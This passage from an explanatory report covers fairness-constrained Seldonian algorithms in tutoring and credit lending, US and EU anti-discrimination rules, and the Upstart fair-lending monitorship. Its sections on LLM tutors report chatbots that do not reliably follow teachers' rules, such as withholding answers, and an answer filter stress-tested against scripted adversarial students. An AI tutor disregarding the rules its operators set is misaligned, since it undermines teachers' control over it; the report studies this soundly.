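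Because of the guarantee, the Seldonian algorithms often returned no model when data were scarce, and in some cases the models they did return were less accurate. With enough data, they consistently returned models about as accurate as the best alternatives, which were often unfair. Seldonian ML's *Tutorial E* repeats the experiment with 50 trials per data size and a newer version of Fairlearn. That version's models were almost as accurate as possible with nearly any amount of data, but they still broke the limits, especially the one on disparate impact.

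Researchers, not educators, chose these limits. They took the measures from the machine-learning literature and set the tolerances "for illustrative purposes". The tutorial gives the tolerance for demographic parity as 0.2 instead of 0.15, and an admissions officer might consider both values far too loose.

In *Example*, a winning entry in a 2023 student competition, Yerawar, Reddy and Pimpalkhute predicted which of 32,593 Open University students would pass their courses. They set limits based on gender, disability and prior education, again using standard formulas. For prior education, an ordinary model often broke the limits, while the quasi-Seldonian one always met them and performed about as well.

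### Choosing a tutorial for each person

Choosing a tutorial for each student is a contextual bandit problem, in which a system chooses one action per person and observes only the result of that action. In 2019, Metevier and other members of the research group presented RobinHood, a Seldonian algorithm that learns such choices from logged data. Like the insulin algorithm, it uses importance sampling.

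For the tutoring experiment, the researchers invented an arithmetic operation: divide the first number by 10, round up, and multiply by the second. For 16 and 4, the answer is 2 × 4 = 8. Participants read a tutorial and then answered ten questions. There were three tutorials:

- The first explained the operation with computer code and examples.
- The second was convoluted and had fewer examples.
- The third gave men a clear definition and women a wrong one.

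One version of the experiment used two tutorials and 1,988 participants. The other used all three tutorials and 2,581 participants, including 1,403 women. In the second version, the researchers reweighted the records to imitate a population that was 80% male. The following invented scores show why the reweighting matters.

| | Men's average | Women's average | Overall, if 50% are men | Overall, if 80% are men |
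|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tutorial | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Third tutorial | 8.5 | 3.0 | 5.75 | 7.4 |

If a system has to give everyone the same tutorial and aims for the highest overall average, it will pick the third tutorial when most students are men. A limit requiring women to average at least 6 would prevent this.

UMass Amherst reports that the algorithm avoided unfair behavior in this experiment and in two others, on loans and crime prediction. In one of the loan tests, the gap in approval rates between men and women could be at most 0.23. Other algorithms soon met that limit too, so it ruled out little of what they would have chosen without it. The tutoring experiment is a harder test, but its harm was deliberate and obvious. Real tutorials are more likely to differ in subtle ways that take more data to detect. A reviewer quoted in *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability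 Fairness Guarantees* (NeurIPS, 2019) objected to calling the results "fair" because the algorithm only makes a model meet statistical conditions.

The researchers proved that RobinHood almost always returns a policy once it has enough data, if some policy meets the limits by some margin and certain smoothness conditions hold. Thomas and colleagues had left open whether the same was true of their own general-purpose algorithm.

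RobinHood can also compare each group's results with the best that group could achieve. Suppose the best available teaching would bring one group of pupils to an average of 80 points and another, which started further behind, to 65. A policy that brings them to 75 and 60 would break a limit of 10 points on the gap between groups, even though both groups are within 10% of their best possible result. Nobody knows which policy is best for a group, so the algorithm computes an upper bound on the group's average result under each policy and uses the highest. This doesn't multiply the failure probability by the number of policies, because the highest bound can be too low only if the bound for the best policy is too low, which happens with probability at most δ.

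RobinHood's search method is a practical weakness. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) notes that RobinHood is hard to apply to large data sets with many variables, the kind online tutoring produces. For comparison, Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, describe a tutoring system that learns which hint or other help to give after a wrong answer. They assessed 43,000 such actions with data from a million students. The system is designed to optimize learning, which is an objective rather than a limit.

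### Rules that teachers write for chatbots

Teachers have more direct control over tutors built on language models because they can write rules in ordinary language. In *Will It Teach as Intended?*, Riahi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 27 middle school teachers about an hour to build and test chatbots. Each teacher described the chatbot's purpose in one box and its rules in another, and the software inserted both into the language model's instructions. Fourteen teachers used the rules box to set boundaries, such as not giving direct answers or not discussing other topics.

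The researchers then had a language model rate how well the chatbots' replies matched these settings, after checking a sample of its ratings against their own. Of the 27 chatbots, 24 passed on answering what the user asked, but only 19 passed on following the rules and 16 on serving the stated purpose. A chatbot could pass on rules by following most of them, so one that passed might still have given away answers. One teacher found that "don't give the answer" worked with one language model but not with another. These rules are instructions to the model, so a school that switches models can't assume they will still work.

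An instruction can also work as written and still leave students without the help they need. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) studies a chemistry tutor controlled entirely by its prompt. The researchers took 150 moments when students were stuck and generated new replies under different prompts. Without special instructions, the tutor gave the answer in 50.7% of its replies. When told not to give the answer, it asked a follow-up question every time.

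However, in 1,260 real sessions with a more detailed prompt, questions became less useful the longer a student was stuck. After a scripted question failed, students recovered on the next turn in 28.1% of cases if the tutor repeated it, and in 39.8% if the tutor addressed their error instead. The tutor didn't choose between these replies at random, so the two groups of students may have differed. Still, a teacher who only forbids giving answers hasn't specified what the tutor should do when a question fails.

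The teacher could use an outcome score to turn this concern into a behavioral constraint. They could mark every session in which a student stayed stuck for more than five turns, and require that this happen in at most 10% of sessions. With 1,260 independent sessions and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's margin is about 3.5 percentage points, so a tutor would pass if students got stuck for that long in at most 6.5% of those sessions.

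Other tools give teachers menus or controls instead of a blank text box. In *ELEVATE* (2026), teachers choose settings such as the topic, grade level and amount of help. The software turns these into instructions, in the form of prompt templates, and into rules that the server applies however a student phrases a request. *PIVOT* (2026) makes a particular teaching move more likely by changing a language model's internal activity rather than relying on a written prompt. In a study with 30 teachers, 73.3% preferred the resulting conversations to those of an unmodified tutor. Like an instruction, though, *PIVOT* has no test that limits how often it fails.

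### Filtering a tutor's answers

Pisan (2026), in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, argues that instructing the model to withhold the solution is too unreliable on its own when a frustrated student keeps asking for it. Pisan's programming tutor, built for two university courses, ranks help on eight levels, from encouragement to a complete solution. For each reply, ordinary code sets the highest level allowed, based on the student's progress. This code never reads the student's messages, so asking for more help can't raise the limit. A second program removes solution code from the tutor's reply, and a separate language model checks risky replies before the student sees them. The instructor can switch on full solutions, except during exams.

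For this filter, Pisan required at least 95% of replies in adversarial conversations to stay within the allowed level, and at most 5% of replies to genuine requests for help to need revision. The 95% is the share of replies that must comply, not a confidence level. The second requirement matters because students who get too little help may go back to an ordinary chatbot. The tutor met both requirements, but in conversations with scripted characters rather than students. Real students may find ways around the filter that the scripts did not include.

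### Obstacles in schools

A single class is too small for most guarantees about groups. Suppose a school wants software to recommend extra help to boys and girls at rates that differ by at most 0.15, with δ = 0.05. The table uses the same Hoeffding intervals as the lender's test, for the case where half the pupils are girls and all the records are available for the safety test.

| Pupils in the safety data | Margin added to the observed gap | Largest observed gap that passes |
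|---|---|---|
| 30 (a class) | 0.76 | None |
| 800 (a school) | 0.148 | 0.002 |
| 10,000 (a district) | 0.042 | 0.108 |

Schools could pool their records, but the guarantee would then apply to the district as a whole, not to any one class. Pupils in the same class also share a teacher and influence each other, so their records aren't independent. If the limit is on a single average and the correlation between classmates is 0.1, 10,000 records from classes of 30 contain only about as much information as 2,600 independent ones.

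Missing group data is another obstacle. A school that doesn't record family income or disability can't test for gaps between those groups, and collecting the data creates privacy risks. A partial solution is to use a model trained and tested on another district's labeled records. If pupils within each group are otherwise similar in both places, Giguere and colleagues' method for changing populations could extend the model's guarantee to the school, which would need to know only each group's approximate share of its pupils.

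Pupils rarely write the limits that affect them. Teachers in Riahi and colleagues' study wanted alerts about pupils who were struggling or off task, but one warned that parents might object to constant monitoring. A pupil might want to limit how much of a conversation with the tutoring system the teacher can read, while the teacher might want to limit how much help the system gives.

In England, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025, updated January 2026) sets standards for these products, addressed mainly to suppliers. According to Stone King's *The DfE updates its Gen AI product safety standards*, products should report to teachers how often pupils ask the software to do their thinking for them and how often it complies. *Generative AI in Education* (2026) records that more than 1,000 pupils took part in discussions while the department was revising the standards, though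 they could not set or veto a limit. The department has also promised to consult on a safety certification scheme, according to AIEOU's *Call for Submissions*. Such a scheme could require suppliers to test limits that pupils helped choose, using records from many schools, which no single teacher could do.

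## Lending: credit decisions and anti-discrimination law

Many US lenders already test their credit models for differences between groups because anti-discrimination law gives them a reason to. No lender appears to use a Seldonian algorithm for this. The research group's evidence on credit comes from stored data, as in the loan experiment by Metevier and colleagues and the worked example that accompanies the group's software.

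### The toolkit's credit-risk example

The Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial D* trains a model to predict whether someone is a high or low credit risk. It uses a public German data set with 20 attributes for each of 1,000 people. The file has no separate column for sex, so the developers worked it out from a column that combines sex and marital status. They then wrote this limit, with δ = 0.05:

min((PR | [M])/(PR | [F]), (PR | [F])/(PR | [M])) >= 0.9

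PR is the share of people the model predicts to be high-risk, so neither sex's share may be less than 90% of the other's. The algorithm selects a model using 400 of the records and tests it on the other 600. It is quasi-Seldonian because it relies on Student's t-test. The developers stress that their definitions of fairness are only illustrations.

To measure failure rates, the developers treated the 1,000 people as the whole population. They drew 50 data sets from it with replacement, then trained each type of model on 15 amounts of data, from one record to all 1,000.

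| | How often it returned a model | How often the model broke the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-Seldonian algorithm | Needed the most data, and sometimes returned NSF even with 1,000 records | Never |
| Ordinary logistic regression | Nearly always, except with tiny samples | Often |
| Fairlearn, at four settings | Nearly always, except with tiny samples | Often |
| Random guessing | Always | Never |

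With close to 1,000 records, the quasi-Seldonian models predicted almost as well as logistic regression. The comparison used log loss, which penalizes confident wrong predictions most heavily, so it doesn't measure how many more people the constrained models would misclassify. Random guessing met the fairness limit because it flags half of each sex, but its predictions are useless to a lender.

Fifty trials per data size are too few to confirm a failure rate below 5%, because even with a true rate of almost 6%, there is about a 5% chance of seeing no violations in 50 trials.

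Fairlearn may have been at a disadvantage because it defines the limit differently, comparing one group, here men, with the average for everyone. If a model flags 50% of men and 40% of women, and half the people are men, the average is 45%. Fairlearn's ratio is then 0.45/0.50 = 0.9, while comparing women directly with men gives 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. Fairlearn's models still broke the limit frequently when the developers used Fairlearn's definition for both methods.

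### The four-fifths rule as a constraint

A lender who copies this example could limit the wrong ratio. The data set codes high risk as 1, so PR counts the people a bank would probably refuse. Suppose a model flags 90% of women and 82% of men. The ratio is 0.91, which meets the limit. But if the bank approves everyone else, it approves 10% of women and 18% of men, a ratio of 0.56.

The four-fifths rule (the 80% rule for hiring) compares favorable outcomes. For loans, the constraint function is

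g = 0.8 − (approval rate of the protected group) / (approval rate of the comparison group)

With the tutorial's coding, the approval rate is 1 − PR, so a lender who wants to protect women would type:

0.8 - (1 - (PR | [F]))/(1 - (PR | [M])) <= 0

Specialists in lending discrimination call this the adverse impact ratio. The law firm Relman Colfax used it to examine the credit model of Upstart, an online lending platform. The firm's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021) calls for further investigation of a difference in approvals if the ratio is below 0.90 and the difference is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 5% of the time.

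The table shows the results of that test and a safety test for two invented lenders. Both have a ratio of 0.85, so the estimate of g is −0.05 for each.

| | Small lender | Large lender |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group, approved | 600 of 1,000 | 6,000 of 10,000 |
| Protected group, approved | 51 of 100 | 5,100 of 10,000 |
| Ratio | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Relman Colfax's test | No action, because the difference could be chance | Investigate |
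| Lower bound on the ratio (Hoeffding, δ = 0.05) | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Safety test with a limit of 0.8 | NSF | Model returned |

The tests reach opposite conclusions about both lenders, partly because they use different thresholds and partly because they put the burden of proof on different sides. With a significance test, a lender has nothing to investigate until the data show a disparity, whereas with a safety test, it gets no model until the data rule out a disparity beyond the limit. A lender with little data is therefore less likely to have to investigate under a significance test, but also less likely to get a model under a safety test.

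### Why passing the test is not compliance

A policy has a disparate impact if it is neutral on its face but puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Relman Colfax describes three steps for deciding whether such a policy is unlawful:

1. Does the policy disproportionately harm a protected group?
2. If so, does it serve a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will repay?
3. If it does, could the lender meet that need with a policy that harms the group less?

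The four-fifths ratio matters only at the first step. A model with a ratio of 0.75 may be lawful if no suitable alternative exists, and one with a ratio of 0.85 may be unlawful if another model would serve the lender as well and reach 0.95. Courts don't apply the four-fifths rule strictly even in hiring. In one case that Relman Colfax cites, a court found enough statistical evidence of discrimination even though some of the disparities would not have triggered the rule.

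The law also prohibits disparate treatment, which means treating applicants differently because of a protected trait. A lender could pass the four-fifths test by setting an easier cutoff for one group, but that would be disparate treatment. Lenders generally may not use protected traits other than age, or close substitutes for them, as variables in a credit model.

A Seldonian algorithm can use group membership for training and testing without making it an input to the finished model. It is unclear whether that is enough to satisfy the law. The Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block a New Jersey rule on disparate impact, arguing that the rule pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The same objection might apply to choosing a model because it meets a limit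 on racial gaps.

An approval ratio also leaves out interest rates, advertising and people who never apply, and it can't show whether the loans leave borrowers better off years later.

### US rules in late 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers most lending in the United States, and Regulation B implements it. From 1977, the regulation recognized disparate impact through a provision called the "effects test". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the regulation, removed that provision on April 22, 2026. In its summary of the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, the agency takes the position that the act does not recognize disparate-impact liability. The change took effect on July 21. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that by then the agency had stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement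 and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead.

Two lawsuits challenge the change. Fair-housing and community groups filed the first in May with two firms, one of which had helped monitor Upstart. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime and that the parties will file arguments until January 12, 2027. It expects the case to reach the Supreme Court. The National Urban League and an association of community development organizations filed the second in Massachusetts on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The new version of the rule applies to lenders unless a court sets it aside.

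Disparate impact still matters outside Regulation B. The Fair Housing Act covers home loans, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under it. States can also have their own disparate-impact rules, as New Jersey does.

These changes affect whether lenders need to look for less discriminatory models. US agencies had never specified exactly how to conduct that search. Lenders had a reason to search because of the third step of the disparate-impact test. Regulation B no longer gives them that reason, but mortgage lenders still have one under the Fair Housing Act.

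The rules on collecting data about applicants' protected traits depend on the type of loan. Regulation B limits when lenders may collect this data, with separate provisions for self-testing and required monitoring. Relman Colfax notes that outside mortgage lending, creditors usually don't know applicants' race, national origin or sex. A rule that the CFPB narrowed in May 2026 will require some small-business lenders to collect data on race and ethnicity, with compliance due from January 1, 2028. The narrower rule no longer requires data on prices and reasons for refusal, which outsiders could have used to investigate a gap in approvals.

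The April rule also removes one way of reducing disparities. Lenders can still run special purpose credit programs for groups that have trouble getting credit, but they may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to define who qualifies.

### Credit scoring under the EU's AI Act

European law treats software that evaluates people's creditworthiness as high-risk AI, as the leasing-industry federation Leaseurope notes. The obligations for such systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. They now apply from December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

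Companies that provide high-risk systems will have to detect, prevent and correct harmful bias. The law does not set a maximum gap between groups or a failure probability, so someone still has to choose both.

The EU has dealt more directly with missing group data. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), already in force, allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. It extends this permission to companies that use the systems, such as banks. The processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, must be inadequate for the purpose. The company must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, and delete it after correcting the bias.

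Some of these conditions could make a safety test harder to organize. For example, a bank may not be allowed to give sensitive records to an independent body to run the test. If the bank deletes the records after correcting one model, it will need new records to test the next.

### When the lender has to guess who is in each group

A lender that doesn't record applicants' group membership has to estimate it before testing a group constraint. For Upstart's applicants, Relman Colfax identified people aged 62 or over from their dates of birth. For sex, it relied on estimates from first names, which assigned a sex only if the name made it at least 80% likely.

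The firm estimated applicants' race and national origin with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which uses an applicant's surname and address to calculate the probability that they belong to each of six categories. Someone with a 50% probability of being Black and a 50% probability of being white counts as half a person in each group's figures. The estimates for American Indian and Alaska Native applicants and for multiracial applicants were too unreliable, so the firm did not test for disparities affecting them, and a limit that depends on this method gives them no protection.

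Wrong guesses about applicants' groups tend to hide disparities. In the next example, software assigns each applicant to one of two groups and misclassifies 10% of each group, with the same error rate for approved and denied applicants.

| | Actual groups | Estimated groups |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants, approved | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 945 of 1,800 (52.5%) |
| White applicants, approved | 5,400 of 9,000 (60%) | 4,905 of 8,200 (59.8%) |
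| Ratio | 0.75 | 0.88 |

Although the software is right 90% of the time, half of the people it labels Black are white, because white applicants outnumber Black applicants nine to one. The model breaks the four-fifths rule, but with these labels it appears to meet the rule comfortably. With twice as many applicants and the same rates, the safety test would return this model. More data wouldn't help, because δ doesn't cover errors in group labels.

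When errors are unrelated to approvals, the distortion follows a simple formula:

estimated gap = true gap × (1 − a − b)

Here a is the share of people labeled Black who are white, and b is the share of people labeled white who are Black. In the example, a = 0.5 and b = 0.012, so a true gap of 15 percentage points shrinks to 7.3. A lender that knew a and b could recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by 1 − a − b, which is 0.488 here. But this also roughly doubles the margin of error, so the test would need about four times as many records to bring it back down.

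Weighting applicants by their estimated probability of belonging to each race can still understate a disparity. Suppose half of all applicants have surnames and addresses that make them 80% likely to be Black, and the other half 20%. Within both halves, the lender approves 45% of Black applicants and 60% of white ones. The weighted approval rates are 49.8% and 55.2%, so the ratio of Black to white approval rates appears to be 0.90 when it is actually 0.75. The weighted figures are accurate if approvals vary only with surname and address, but they understate any difference between Black and white applicants who have similar names and live in similar places.

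**Errors can also exaggerate a disparity.** Suppose 800 of the 1,000 Black applicants live in mostly Black neighborhoods and the lender approves 40% of them. The other 200 live elsewhere, and the lender approves 65% of them. If the software labels those 200 as white and makes no other mistakes, the ratio appears to be 0.67 instead of 0.75. A lender could then get NSF for a model that meets its limit.

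The best remedy is for the lender to learn the true group membership of a random sample of applicants, where the law allows it, and measure the errors. The sample should include both approved and refused applicants so the lender can check whether the errors are related to its decisions.

### The limits on Upstart's model

Upstart's monitorship is a well-documented case of outsiders helping to set limits on a lender's model. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that the company's use of education data could disadvantage graduates of historically Black colleges. Upstart disputed this, but in December it agreed with the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to appoint Relman Colfax as a neutral monitor. Under the agreement (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020), the monitor could choose the tests after consulting the parties. Lawyers and statisticians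 therefore defined what counted as an unacceptable disparity, with input from advocacy groups but not from individual borrowers.

Before the testing began, Upstart had stopped grouping colleges in its model by their students' admission test scores and started using graduates' incomes instead. It also adjusted the figures so that colleges serving mainly one minority group had the same average as the others. For example, a minority-serving college whose graduates earned 10% more than the average for such colleges would count as 10% above the average for all colleges. These changes restricted what went into the model, but the monitor did not measure whether they changed who got loans.

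For its own tests, the monitor took applicants from the first quarter of 2021 and calculated which ones the model would approve, using the same loan amount and term for everyone. It left out people who didn't qualify under any partner bank's rules. Women and Black applicants both had lower approval rates than their comparison groups, but only Black applicants' rate was less than 90% of their comparison group's.

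That result didn't prevent Upstart from using the model. Under the monitor's method, a ratio below 0.90 triggers a search for a less discriminatory alternative. An acceptable alternative must not create a serious new disparity for another group, significantly worsen an existing one, or predict meaningfully less accurately for another group. The threshold also keeps small declines from blocking large improvements. In the monitor's hypothetical example, if any decline were disqualifying, an alternative that raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 would be rejected for lowering the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98.

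The monitor found an alternative that would probably have been viable, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was complete. The monitor then recommended that Upstart apply the same method to future versions. According to the final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), Upstart accepted nearly all the recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold. However, citing operational costs, it planned to use its newest search technique mainly when the ratio fell below 0.80, while the monitor wanted it used whenever the ratio was below 0.90.

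The parties never agreed on how much accuracy Upstart should be willing to lose. Suppose the current model has a prediction error of 5.00%, give or take 0.10 percentage points, and an alternative has an error of 5.06%. The alternative's error falls within that range, so the monitor would presume the alternative serves the business equally well. Upstart instead measures the difference between the models directly. Because both models make predictions for the same applicants, Upstart might find a difference of 0.06 points, give or take 0.02, and conclude the alternative is less accurate.

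Both calculations can be correct. Upstart and the monitor disagree about whether a loss of 0.06 points matters, and a more precise measurement can't settle that. Upstart argued that its lenders and investors are highly sensitive to accuracy. The monitor replied that if an alternative has to match the current model's accuracy exactly, lenders may rarely or never adopt one, because they have already optimized the current model for accuracy.

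Some lenders avoid the argument by setting a tolerance in advance. For example, if a lender doesn't rebuild a model until its performance has dropped by more than 5%, it may accept the same drop from a less discriminatory alternative. In a Seldonian algorithm, this tolerance could be a second constraint alongside the limit on the approval ratio:

g = error of the new model − error of the current model − ε

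The monitorship gave no guarantee comparable to δ. The 5% in its significance test is the chance of a false alarm when two groups really have equal approval rates. It doesn't limit the chance of missing a serious disparity, which can be high when a group has few applicants. The monitor could recommend a model but couldn't require Upstart to use it. The monitor's work ended in 2024, and Regulation B no longer gives Upstart a legal reason to keep the 0.90 threshold.
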